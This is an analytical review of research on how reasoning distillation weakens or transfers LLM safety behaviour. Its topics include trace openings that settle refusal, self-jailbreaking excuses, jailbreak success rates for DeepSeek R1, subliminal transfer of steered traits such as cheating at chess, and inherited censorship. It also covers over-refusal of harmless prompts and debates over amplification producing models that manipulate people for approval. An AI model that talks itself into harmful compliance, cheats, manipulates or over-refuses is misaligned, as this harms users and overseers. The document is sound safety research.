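Yamaguchi and colleagues tested two R1 students, the 7B Qwen and the 8B Llama, along with Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, had each model write five traces per prompt, and sampled five answers from each trace. An automatic judge scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

If a model's decision is set before it starts reasoning, answers that follow the same reasoning trace should vary as much as answers that follow different traces. In all four models, answers that followed the same trace varied less.

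Some of that drop would occur by chance. If one of a prompt's 25 answers complies, the standard deviation of all 25 scores is 0.20, but the average standard deviation within the five groups is 0.08, however the answers are grouped. Shuffling the answers between traces would show how much of the drop is due to chance. But chance is a poor explanation for the clearest prompts, where some traces nearly always led to compliance and others nearly always to refusal.

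Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled 32 of these clear prompts for each of two models, the 8B Llama student and GPT-OSS-20B. They cut each trace after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on, and had the model finish it ten times from each point. In the Llama student, the outcome was often settled after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policies, the outcome was settled more gradually.

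Small differences in the wording of the opening sentence had a large effect on compliance. For a request about identity theft and stolen credit cards, the researchers supplied different opening sentences and sampled 15 completions after each. The table shows the average compliance scores.

| The trace's opening sentence contains | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
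| "I came across this really concerning question" | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| "I'm trying to figure out how to educate someone" | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The two safest openings present the text as a request from another person, while the least safe one presents it as a problem to solve, as a mathematics trace would. The opening about educating someone doesn't fit this pattern well, so this is only a tentative interpretation of one prompt.

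These results favour a version of the shallow-refusal explanation in which the first sentence of the trace plays the role that "Sorry, I can't" plays in a chat model. They also raise a problem for the self-jailbreaking explanation, because if the opening has already settled the outcome, an excuse that appears ten sentences later may have no effect on it. Cutting s1.1-7B's traces sentence by sentence would show whether its refusals disappear at the opening or at the excuse.

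The 32 prompts aren't typical, because the researchers chose ones whose outcomes depend strongly on the trace. The Llama student's parent also had no refusal training, so the experiment shows what leads this student to refuse or comply, but not how a safety-trained model loses its refusals.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that removing a single "refusal direction" from the activations made all four models more compliant. It did so less reliably than earlier researchers had found in chat models, and it somewhat reduced the models' general ability.

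### Testing whether the traces are to blame

If forgetting were the whole explanation, almost any fine-tuning on harmless data should weaken refusal. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (August 2026) reported relevant experiments in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. They fine-tuned several chat models on AM-DeepSeek, a collection of distilled reasoning traces, and counted harmful answers to 300 harmful prompts from the HEx-PHI benchmark. As a control, they trained one of the models on MetaMathQA, whose step-by-step mathematics solutions don't use the markers that enclose a reasoning trace.

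| Model | Training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | AM-DeepSeek | 10.0% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AM-DeepSeek | 13.3% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | AM-DeepSeek, two runs | 7.0% | 6.3% and 4.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | AM-DeepSeek | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| Ministral 3 3B | AM-DeepSeek | 34.0% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | MetaMathQA | 10.0% | 12.7% |

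Every comparison uses the trained model's true parent. The two Qwen2.5-3B runs are the most informative because they start from the same parent and use the same number of examples. Training on traces added 31 harmful answers, while training on ordinary solutions added 8, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The unpaired 95% interval for the gap between the two trained models is about 2 to 14 points, so the choice of data made a difference. However, the two datasets differ in more than the markers; for example, they cover different problems.

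Harmless traces don't always weaken refusal. The larger Qwen model, Gemma and Ministral all gave fewer harmful answers after training on the same collection, with reductions ranging from slight to marked. Ministral is weaker evidence because its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 41.5% to 19.0%, so it may just have become less able to give harmful help.

In the two Qwen models that became less safe, the harm was concentrated in responses with a trace:

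| Model after training | Responses with a trace | Harmful, with a trace | Harmful, without a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46% | 41.7% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 39.2% | 4.2% |

The 3B model gave 61 harmful answers, 58 of them after a reasoning trace, and the 7B model gave 76, 71 of them after a trace. The 14B model wrote a trace for only one of the 300 prompts and didn't become less safe.

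The traces may not have caused the harm, because whether a response included one was left to the model. A response cannot begin with both "I'm sorry" and the marker that opens a trace. The models may have refused the most obviously harmful requests at once and written traces only for the rest. That would fit shallow refusal, with the trace displacing the apology. Forcing each model to answer every prompt both with and without a trace would separate the effect of the trace from this selection effect.

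The content of the traces also fits self-jailbreaking. About 67% of the traces that led to harmful answers mentioned safety or ethics, and more than 90% presented the answer as helping the user.

### A safety direction and a reasoning direction

Zhu and colleagues propose that training for better reasoning pushes the model's activations away from refusal. To measure this, they fed each parent 520 harmful requests, once with a fixed refusal and once with the start of a compliant answer, and used the average difference in activations as a safety direction. For a reasoning direction, they subtracted the average activations for incorrect solutions from those for correct ones.

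In the layers they focused on, the cosine similarity between the reasoning and refusal directions averaged about −0.13, so improving reasoning would push slightly against refusal. But the correct solutions came from reference answers and the model wrote the incorrect ones, so the reasoning direction may partly capture the difference between textbook style and the model's style. Using correct solutions written by the model would remove this problem.

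The movement of activations during training is also hard to interpret. In the 7B model, activations moved away from refusal in all five selected layers. In the 3B model, shifts in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, yet its rate of harmful answers doubled.

Across individual prompts, Zhu and colleagues report that movement along the safety direction correlates with the change in harmfulness at 0.475 in the 3B model and 0.277 in the 7B model. They define movement away from refusal as negative, so if that movement made responses more harmful, the correlation with rising harmfulness should be negative. The positive correlations support their account only if they subtracted the later harmfulness score from the earlier one, and they don't state which order they used.

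Two further tests used *probes*, simple classifiers used to detect information in a model's activations. One probe distinguished harmful prompts from ordinary harmless ones with about 98% accuracy, both before and after training. This supports Yong and Bach's claim that students still recognise harm, and unlike their labelling test, it included harmless prompts.

The other probe predicted from the end of the prompt whether the model would refuse. After training, its accuracy fell to no better than that of always guessing the more common outcome. The paper's introduction describes this drop in accuracy as a fall in the refusal rate to chance level, but the models still avoided a harmful answer to 75% to 80% of the prompts.

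Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that the model recognises harm but no longer acts on it. Yamaguchi and colleagues' results suggest that the model may instead now decide whether to refuse during the trace, so the end of the prompt is too early to look for the decision. Running the probe again after each sentence of the trace would test this.

Penalising movement along the safety direction during training brought harmful answers back to about the parents' level. This is the best causal evidence for the direction, although the 7B model then also wrote far fewer reasoning traces.

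### How small differences add up to drift

Kini and colleagues suggest a broader explanation, that training on traces changes a model's whole distribution of responses and that safe behaviour changes along with it. They measure this *behavioural drift* with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let $P$ be the student, $Q$ the baseline, $x$ the prompt, $z$ the trace and $y$ the answer. The drift is

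$$D = \mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim P}\left[\log\frac{P(z,y\mid x)}{Q(z,y\mid x)}\right]$$

In practice, the tester samples many responses from the student and divides each one's probability under the student by its probability under the baseline. The drift is the average of the logarithms of these ratios. It is zero if the two models have identical distributions.

A model writes the trace first and then the answer, so $P(z,y\mid x) = P(z\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,z)$, and the same holds for $Q$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which splits the drift in two:

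$$D = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(z\mid x)}{Q(z\mid x)}\right]}_{\text{trace}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y\mid x,z)}{Q(y\mid x,z)}\right]}_{\text{answer}}$$

The answer term compares the two models when both are given the student's trace. It can be small even when the models would answer very differently on their own, because the trace may lead both to the same answer.

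The trace term splits again, into one contribution per token:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(z\mid x)}{Q(z\mid x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|z|}\log\frac{P(z_t\mid x,z_{<t})}{Q(z_t\mid x,z_{<t})}\right]$$

Suppose the contribution averages 0.1 per token, so the student typically gives its own next token about 1.1 times the probability that the baseline gives it. The drift is then 2 over a 20-token reply and 200 over a 2,000-token trace. A student that writes long traces can therefore have a very large drift even if it differs only slightly from the baseline at each step.

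Formatting can also dominate the total. A single token adds 20.7 if the student assigns it a probability near 1 and the baseline assigns it one in a billion. The marker that opens a trace has nothing to do with safety, but it could be such a token.

### Does drift predict the damage?

Kini and colleagues measured drift for three 1.5B reasoning models, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the baseline. The table shows the results under neutral instructions alongside the behaviour they are meant to explain. The baseline refused none of the moral scenarios and had a toxicity score of 11.9.

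| Model | Drift, moral scenarios | Refusals | Drift, toxicity prompts | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 19 | 46% | 346 | 23.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 27 | 50% | 357 | 23.3 |
| s1.1-1.5B | 410 | 100% | 474 | 40.4 |

On each kind of prompt, the model with the most drift also changed most. This is weak evidence because DeepScaleR was built from the R1 student, so there are little more than two independent cases.

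When comparing different kinds of prompt, drift is a poor guide to how much behavior changes. For the R1 student, a drift of 27 came with a 50-point rise in refusals of harmless moral questions, while a drift of 357 came with an 11-point rise in toxicity. Response length may explain much of this. The moral scenarios ask for a one- or two-word verdict, and the toxicity prompts ask for about 150 words. If the toxicity responses averaged 200 tokens, a drift of 357 would be about 1.8 per token. With another 1,000 tokens of reasoning trace, it would be about 0.3. Kini and colleagues don't report the lengths needed to calculate the actual figure.

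Drift also does not show whether a change is good or bad. The four R1 students were on average about as toxic as their siblings, but the smallest, with a drift of 357, was nearly twice as toxic as its sibling, while the 7B student was about half as toxic as its sibling. The 7B student's responses must differ considerably from its sibling's, so its drift is probably large too.

The baseline is also a problem, because the R1 student started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, not the chat model, so its 357 includes differences that existed before distillation. Only the s1.1 row measures drift from a true parent. Kini and colleagues describe the analysis as diagnostic, not causal. A more useful report would give the drift per token from the true parent, separately for the trace and the answer, on both harmful and harmless prompts.

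The split between trace and answer also allows a more direct experiment. A tester can take traces that led a student to comply, insert each one into the true parent's response, and let the parent write the answer. If the parent complies, the trace alone is enough to produce the unsafe answer. If it refuses, training must also have changed how the student acts on its own trace. The tester should repeat this with traces that ended in refusal, because any unfamiliar trace might disrupt a chat model, regardless of its content.

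Yong and Bach ran a similar experiment. They added s1.1-7B's self-jailbreaking sentences to harmful prompts and found that this could overcome refusals in its parent and in chat models from other families. But in a prompt, a model may take "maybe they want to do it for storytelling" as information from the user. Putting the same sentences in the parent's response instead would show whether they also work as reasoning.

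## Checking what the student takes over from its teacher

Forgetting, shallow refusal and self-jailbreaking are all ways a student loses something its parent had. A student may also pick up unsafe behaviour from its teacher, and a developer can't tell from a single unsafe answer which has happened. The difference matters because choosing a safer teacher helps only if the teacher is the source of the problem.

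### Changing only the teacher

Researchers can separate the two causes by training two students from the same parent, with the same prompts and settings, and changing only the model that writes the responses. Any difference between the students then comes from the teacher.

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, ran this test with two versions of one teacher, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They weakened one version's refusals by steering its activations along a refusal direction with strength $\alpha$, where a more negative $\alpha$ means the model refuses less. Both versions answered the same set of up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and the team kept a prompt only if both answers were usable. Every student started from the unsteered model. The team then repeated the experiment with Llama-2-7B-Chat and tested all the models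 on 100 harmful prompts.

| Steering strength $\alpha$ | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Llama teacher | Llama student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 4% | 6% | 1% | 2% |
| −0.10 | 23% | 12% | 14% | 1% |
| −0.15 | 59% | 25% | 45% | 5% |
| −0.20 | 83% | 41% | 94% | 25% |
| −0.25 | 92% | 60% | 97% | 33% |

The figures are attack success rates. The control students ended up within two points of their parents, so training on harmless answers cost almost no refusal by itself. Nearly all of the Qwen student's 60% therefore came from the teacher, although no training prompt was harmful. König and colleagues summarise this with a *transfer ratio*,

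$$\tau = \frac{S_\alpha - S_0}{T_\alpha - T_0}$$

where $T$ is the teacher's attack success rate and $S$ the student's. At the strongest steering, $\tau$ is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61 for Qwen and 0.32 for Llama.

They also conclude that Llama has a sharp threshold below which nothing transfers. But the Llama teacher's rate jumps from 45% to 94% between two settings with no measurement in between, so a gradual rise is equally possible.

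The steered answers may also have differed visibly from the unsteered ones. A model with weakened refusals might leave out warnings even when it answers a harmless question, and the team removed only broken responses. König and colleagues recommend that future work include a control teacher steered equally hard in a random direction, which would show whether the refusal direction itself matters.

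Their students trained on short answers, but the same kind of test is already possible with reasoning traces, because s1-32B trained on traces from Gemini and s1.1-32B on traces from R1. The two models' privacy results differ, which suggests that the teacher matters. Running both models on plain harmful requests would show whether R1's traces also weaken refusal more than Gemini's do.

A safer teacher doesn't reliably produce a safer student. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, had seven reasoning models write safety traces for the same prompts and trained six chat models on them. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses, but students of larger or safer teachers weren't consistently safer. One likely reason is that a filter removed each teacher's harmful responses before training, which removed much of the difference between the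 teachers.

Pathmanathan and Huang also looked for the source of the unsafe answers that remained. For each answer, they measured how far the student's token probabilities had moved from its parent's. The distance was smaller on average for unsafe answers, which suggests that these came from the parent. But the distances for safe and unsafe answers overlap too much for a tester to tell whether any single answer came from the parent or the teacher.

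The reverse test keeps the same teacher and changes the parent. R1's students suit this test because their parents come from two companies. Green and colleagues found that these students repeated personal data in their traces about as often as R1 did. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the same opening sentences tended to determine whether a Llama student and a Qwen student refused. When students with unrelated parents share such behavior, the teacher is the most likely source.

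### R1's own safety record

A tester who claims that a student inherited a fault has to show that the teacher has it. DeepSeek tested R1 and V3 on 1,120 questions of its own, half in Chinese and half in English, then repeated the test with the questions wrapped in jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o sorted the responses into safe, unsafe and rejected. The filter in the table is the keyword check and V3 review that DeepSeek's service uses.

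| | V3 | V3 with filter | R1 | R1 with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, plain questions | 17.6% | 5.3% | 25.2% | 8.5% |
| Unsafe, jailbreaks | 36.4% | 2.3% | 85.9% | 4.3% |
| Rejected, plain questions | 8.1% | 25.4% | 5.6% | 27.3% |
| Rejected, jailbreaks | 8.9% | 46.5% | 1.9% | 87.3% |

R1 is somewhat less safe than V3 on plain questions and far less safe under jailbreaks when the filter is off. Turning the filter on makes R1 look safe under jailbreaks, mainly because the system then rejects almost everything.

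*DeepSeek-R1* describes R1 as performing exceptionally well on illegal and criminal behaviour, but only the filtered model's unsafe rate of 6.6% fits that description. Without the filter, the rate in this category is 28.9%, the highest of any model in the comparison.

DeepSeek also reports an average over six public safety benchmarks, where higher is safer. R1 scores 95.0% with the filter and 85.9% without it. Only the HarmBench score differs between the two averages, falling from 89.3% to 35.0% without the filter. DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench result largely to copyright, since R1 writes out song lyrics on request. Hiding the trace raises R1's unfiltered HarmBench score to 58.0%, compared with 67.0% for V3.

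Outside researchers found differences in the same direction. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found R1 more likely than V3 to give harmful information, and good at writing jailbreaks that worked on other models. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 produced ten times as many unsafe responses as OpenAI's o3-mini. That comparison is less informative about the models themselves because a safeguard in OpenAI's service rejected 44.8% of the prompts, apparently before they reached o3-mini.

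None of these figures is for the students' main teacher, the earlier R1 checkpoint, which had no harmlessness training and was probably less safe than the released model.

The filter also matters when someone distils a hosted model without permission. The copy learns from text, so it can't include a filter that runs outside the model. If the host finds the copy less safe than its own service, the missing filter accounts for part of the gap. Good evidence that copying removed safeguards would include the names of the copy and its parent, and attack success rates on the same prompts for the copy, the parent with its filter, and the parent without it.

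### Traits that pass through unrelated data

R1's mathematics traces contain no harmful requests, but an unsafe habit might still pass through them by *subliminal learning*. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experimental design. Researchers tell a teacher that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They check that the data never mention the trait and train a student on the numbers alone. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names the cat.

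That paper links the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small added matrices instead of the whole model. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found it in a small model when they trained all the parameters.

The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a Qwen model to cheat at a computer chess game, then trained copies of the original model on number sequences generated by the steered model. These students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original. In another experiment, they trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. Its students, trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with male names.

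Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this when teacher and student start from the same parameters. A simplified version of the argument runs as follows. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting point and $\theta_0 + \Delta_T$ the teacher after a small change, such as learning to love cats. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the starting model's by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output changes with each parameter. If the student takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's outputs, its parameters move by

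$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. The theorem doesn't establish how large the effect will be.

If the student starts from different parameters, its own matrix replaces one of the two $J$s, and the product can have either sign. If it has a different architecture, the two changes don't have the same number of entries. R1 was trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base and its students from Qwen and Llama checkpoints, so the theorem doesn't cover them. It is more relevant to R1 itself. According to Marjanović and colleagues, DeepSeek restarted from V3-Base to train R1 on the 800,000 examples, most of which were generated by a checkpoint that was also trained from V3-Base.

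Transfer between different models is still possible, though not guaranteed. Tang and colleagues trained many small student models on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, then counted the students that were more likely than every control to name that animal.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain in those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
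| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The last column leaves out the students that didn't beat the controls, so the typical effect between different models is even smaller. These models have between 160 million and about a billion parameters, but larger ones show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote a million number sequences while prompted to love cats. A student from the same model then named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while an 8B Llama student did so in a few percent. Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer when a Qwen model that had learned to count letters taught an Nvidia model.

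Reasoning distillation may pass on less than these experiments suggest, because the chess students and the main French students trained on the teacher's probabilities for each token, while R1's students received only text. With text alone, the French habit needed 50 times as much data and reached 17% at best. But reasoning traces are in ordinary language, which may make transfer easier. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites earlier work in which traits crossed between model families more readily through language than through numbers.

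None of these experiments used long reasoning traces. A tester could address this by repeating the König experiment with a steered reasoning model as the teacher, mathematics questions as the prompts, and two students, one built from the teacher's parent model and one from a different model family.

### Inherited political censorship

R1 avoids some political subjects that are sensitive in China, usually by skipping its reasoning trace and giving a set patriotic answer. Most Western models don't do this, so this behavior can help show what a student took from R1.

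In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three American models classified as harmless. V3 censored 13.4% of them. The six students released in January censored between 0.15% and 0.30%, which suggests that distillation removed nearly all of the censorship.

*Steering the CensorShip* (2025) reports something very different for three of the same students, using 1,455 politically sensitive prompts.

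| Student | Censored (Naseh and colleagues) | Refused (*Steering the CensorShip*) | Skipped the trace (*Steering the CensorShip*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.26% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.29% | 32.4% | 75.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.30% | 43.6% | 74.8% |

In the second test, the students refused 7% to 26% of harmful prompts and refused sensitive prompts more often. The prompts may explain some of the conflict, since many in the second collection were chosen because a Qwen chat model had refused them.

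The chat template is a more likely cause. In *Steering the CensorShip*, each response began with the marker that opens a trace, and the model could close the trace at once. DeepSeek recommends adding a line break after the marker, which makes the model reason. If the software in the first test added that line break, the students could hardly have censored in R1's usual way. Running the same prompts with both templates would show whether the template is the cause.

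The 70B student is the clearest evidence that some censorship came from the teacher, because its parent is Meta's chat model. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) searched this student and its parent for topics they refuse. The two lists differed substantially, and the student's included criticism of the Chinese Communist Party. The search shows that such refusals exist but doesn't measure how common they are, so the overall rate could be low.

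A few censored answers among DeepSeek's general examples would be enough to explain this inheritance, without any subliminal effect. Naseh and colleagues added censored answers about Taiwan to the 1,000 s1 examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the result. With 30 added answers, the student censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With only 10, it censored 82%, or 98.5% when all 10 used the same refusal sentence. Mathematics scores hardly changed, but censorship spread to other political topics, and the student began to skip its reasoning trace on some science questions.

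If 3% of the training data can teach a model to refuse this reliably, a small number of ordinary safety refusals in DeepSeek's data could also explain why the 70B student kept most of its refusals. Anyone with the training data should search it for refusals before looking for hidden signals.

### Copying a safer teacher's refusals

Training a student on refusals doesn't always make it safer. In February 2026, Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to pass on the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini to three chat models. They sent o1-mini about 28,000 unsafe prompts in ten languages and trained the chat models on its replies, without reasoning traces. The table shows the attack success rate on 3,150 other prompts in ten languages, six of which, including Swahili, were not in the training data.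 The rate for o1-mini was 3.1%.

| Student | Before | Trained on all replies | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Repeated training runs confirmed the rise for Gemma and Qwen, but the Llama increase could be chance.

About a third of o1-mini's replies were what the team calls "boundary" responses, which address sensitive subjects carefully without being harmful. A small student trained on them may learn to answer such questions without learning to judge where to stop, as a more capable model can. After training without these replies, two of the students were safer than before. Removing them also made the training set smaller, so the comparison needs a control student trained with the same number of replies removed at random.

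Zhang and colleagues also blame forgetting and the amplification of o1-mini's weaknesses. Forgetting has some support, since all three students lost 5 to 8 points on grade-school mathematics, even without the boundary replies. They didn't test amplification, which they could do by training a control student on its parent's own replies to the same prompts, as König and colleagues did. If that student became just as unsafe, o1-mini's weaknesses wouldn't be the cause.

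Part of the rise for Qwen3-8B may reflect better language skills. Before training, 87% of its Swahili responses were unintelligible or irrelevant. After training, that share fell by about 10 points, and the share of unsafe responses rose correspondingly. Testers working in several languages should therefore report unusable responses separately, because a student that learns to write Swahili will look less safe than a parent that couldn't write it.

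## Checking models trained by repeated distillation and amplification

R1's students and the s1.1 models each learned once, from a separate teacher. A developer can also repeat the process, using each version of a model to train the next. DeepSeek did one round of this when it trained R1 on traces from an earlier R1 checkpoint. With more rounds, a tester also has to check whether small losses of safety add up.

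The best-known plan of this kind is *iterated distillation and amplification* (IDA). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed it as a way to keep increasingly capable models safe. Since 2025, the company Deep Cogito has used the same name for a method of making models more capable.

### The original proposal

Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) explains the problem that Christiano wanted to solve. A model that closely imitates human judgement is fairly safe, but it can't do much that people can't. A model trained to maximise some measure of success may surpass people, but the measure will leave out things they care about.

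IDA tries to reach higher ability through imitation alone. In the *amplification* step, a person uses many copies of the current model as assistants. One copy might schedule a client's meetings while another balances the client's budget, and the person combines the results. This system does better work than a single copy, but it is slow and expensive. In the *distillation* step, a new model learns to produce the system's results directly. The person then works with copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats:

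$$A_{n+1} = \text{Distill}(\text{Amplify}(H, A_n))$$

Here $H$ is the person and $A_n$ is the model after $n$ rounds.

AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, learned in a similar way to IDA. Its network suggested moves, a search explored where they led, and the network then learned to predict the search's choices. But the rules of Go determine who has won, so every round of training had an outside check. IDA has no such check, so the goal comes only from how the person divides tasks and combines answers.

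### What the 2018 experiments tested

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the method on five small computational problems. In one, the model is given a list that maps each of 64 items to another item, and must find where an item ends up after up to 63 steps.

The model begins by answering at random. The overseer can look up single steps in the list, so it can answer a two-step question without help. Once the model has learned to answer two-step questions, the overseer can solve a four-step question by asking the model two of them. The model then learns to answer four-step questions directly, and so on.

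The models learned all five tasks almost as quickly as models trained on correct answers. The overseer had to demonstrate only 6,000 to 24,000 decompositions per task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples.

However, the overseer was a hand-written program, and Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can divide up real tasks this way. The experiments also didn't test safety, since none of the questions called for a refusal.

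The experiments show how errors can spread. The amplified system needs several correct answers from the model to produce one correct answer of its own. If the model is right 98% of the time and the system needs four independent answers, the system will be right about 92% of the time. The new model then imitates the system imperfectly. In these tasks, further training could correct the errors at each level, and the researchers could check the answers. Mistakes about what is harmful are much harder to detect.

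The trained model may also reach the overseer's answers by a completely different method, so inspecting the amplified system's steps isn't a substitute for testing the model distilled from it.

### Does each step preserve alignment?

In this debate, a model is *aligned* if it acts in the interests of the people it works for. Cotra lists two conditions that IDA seems to need. Distillation must produce a model that behaves as its overseer would, without losing anything important that the overseer values. Amplification must combine copies of an aligned model without introducing harmful aims. Cotra presents these as assumptions and notes that nobody had yet found procedures that met them.

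The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged both in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies. On amplification, he argued that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole. If thousands of well-meaning people each work for one day on a small piece of a vast calculation, and none of them understands what the calculation does, their good intentions can't guide it.

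Christiano agreed that aligned agents could together do something unaligned, but replied that IDA doesn't assume the claim Yudkowsky attacked. Christiano thought misalignment results from particular optimisation pressures. The plan is to build weak agents without those pressures, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. Whether this can work depends on how far hard thinking can be divided into parts, which Christiano hoped to settle by experiment.

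On distillation, Yudkowsky accepted that a perfect imitation of a good person would be as good as that person, but asked how quickly this guarantee weakens as the imitation gets worse. An imitation that only seems human to a judge could differ from a human in any way the judge can't detect. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible and proposed adding a smarter overseer with some access to the model's internal workings, and methods for finding situations in which the model would behave badly. If either proved impossible, Christiano wrote, "I'll be largely convinced that I'm doomed."

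The s1.1 models are a small example of the problem, because they lost many refusals while learning to imitate R1's traces.

Stuart Armstrong also objected, in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), that a model is aligned only for certain tasks and powers. For example, a spam filter is harmless while it can only sort mail. A round of IDA might preserve good behaviour on every old task and still produce a model that behaves badly on the new tasks it can do.

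Armstrong also worried that if the person keeps the plans they like best and the next model learns from those, a few rounds could produce models that are extremely good at winning approval, including by manipulation. A commenter replied that Christiano was aiming for something less demanding than a model with perfect values. Each model would try to help the user and keep the user in control, which might be easier to learn and more tolerant of errors. The commenter added that this advantage might not be real.

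### How small losses add up

Suppose each new version refuses 98% as many harmful requests as the version before it. After ten rounds, the model would refuse $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%, as many as the original. At 99.5% per round it would refuse about 95% as many, and at 95% per round only about 60%.

A single round of this kind can easily pass a safety test. Suppose the original model refuses 300 of 313 harmful prompts, and the first round causes a net loss of six refusals. The model might stop refusing ten prompts and start refusing four others. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time, so the tester would find no clear change. After ten such rounds, the model would have lost about 55 refusals, which is easy to detect. Testers therefore need to compare each version with the original model as well as with the previous version.

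Losses from different rounds may not be independent. The first round could remove the most fragile refusals and leave the rest intact, so that the rate levels off near 98%. Or each round could weaken the refusals that remain, so that later rounds do more damage than earlier ones. Testers can tell these patterns apart only by measuring several rounds.

### The Cogito models

Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) introduced five models that the company says it trained with iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). In the amplification step, a model spends more computation on a problem, for example by writing out its reasoning, checking answers or sampling several responses. Distillation then trains the improved result into the model's parameters.

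Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) emphasizes the second step. The company wants a model to predict where its reasoning would lead without writing it all out. It also gave its largest model a training signal on the reasoning itself, not only the final answer. Deep Cogito's *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025) describes similar supervision.

| Release | Date | Parameters | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
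| v1 | 8 April 2025 | 3, 8, 14, 32 and 70 billion | Pretrained Llama and Qwen checkpoints |
| v2 | 31 July 2025 | 70, 109, 405 and 671 billion | Llama models for the first three, a DeepSeek model for the largest |
| v2.1 | 19 November 2025 | 671 billion | The same DeepSeek model |

The company says the largest v2 model writes reasoning traces 60% shorter than the updated R1's. It also says its models had cost less than $3.5 million in total up to that point.

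Deep Cogito calls IDA an "alignment strategy", but its method differs from Christiano's in ways that matter for safety. Christiano's amplified system is built around a person, whose decisions determine its goal. In the process Deep Cogito describes, the model itself does the extra work. The company presents this mainly as a way to make models smarter than their overseers, and doesn't explain in its posts what would keep the model's goals in line with anyone's wishes.

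The posts also don't give the number of rounds, the training prompts or the rule for choosing among sampled responses. That rule could affect refusal. If a model answers a certain request unsafely one time in ten, a batch of eight samples has a 57% chance of containing at least one unsafe answer. A rule that favours complete, detailed answers might pick that one, and distillation would then teach the model to give it routinely. The posts don't show that this happened, but the possibility is a good reason to test the amplified system too.

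Even the parent of v2.1 is uncertain. Deep Cogito says it used a DeepSeek base model from November 2024. The Decoder's *The "best open-weight LLM from a US company" is a finetuned Deepseek model* notes that DeepSeek-V3-Base wasn't released until December, and suggests the parent was an earlier model, R1-Lite. The European Open Source AI Index's *Cogito* entry lists V3-Base instead, and reports that no source was found for the data used after pretraining. The entry confuses Deep Cogito with another company, so it isn't fully reliable, but V3-Base is the more likely parent because it has the same number of parameters as v2.1.

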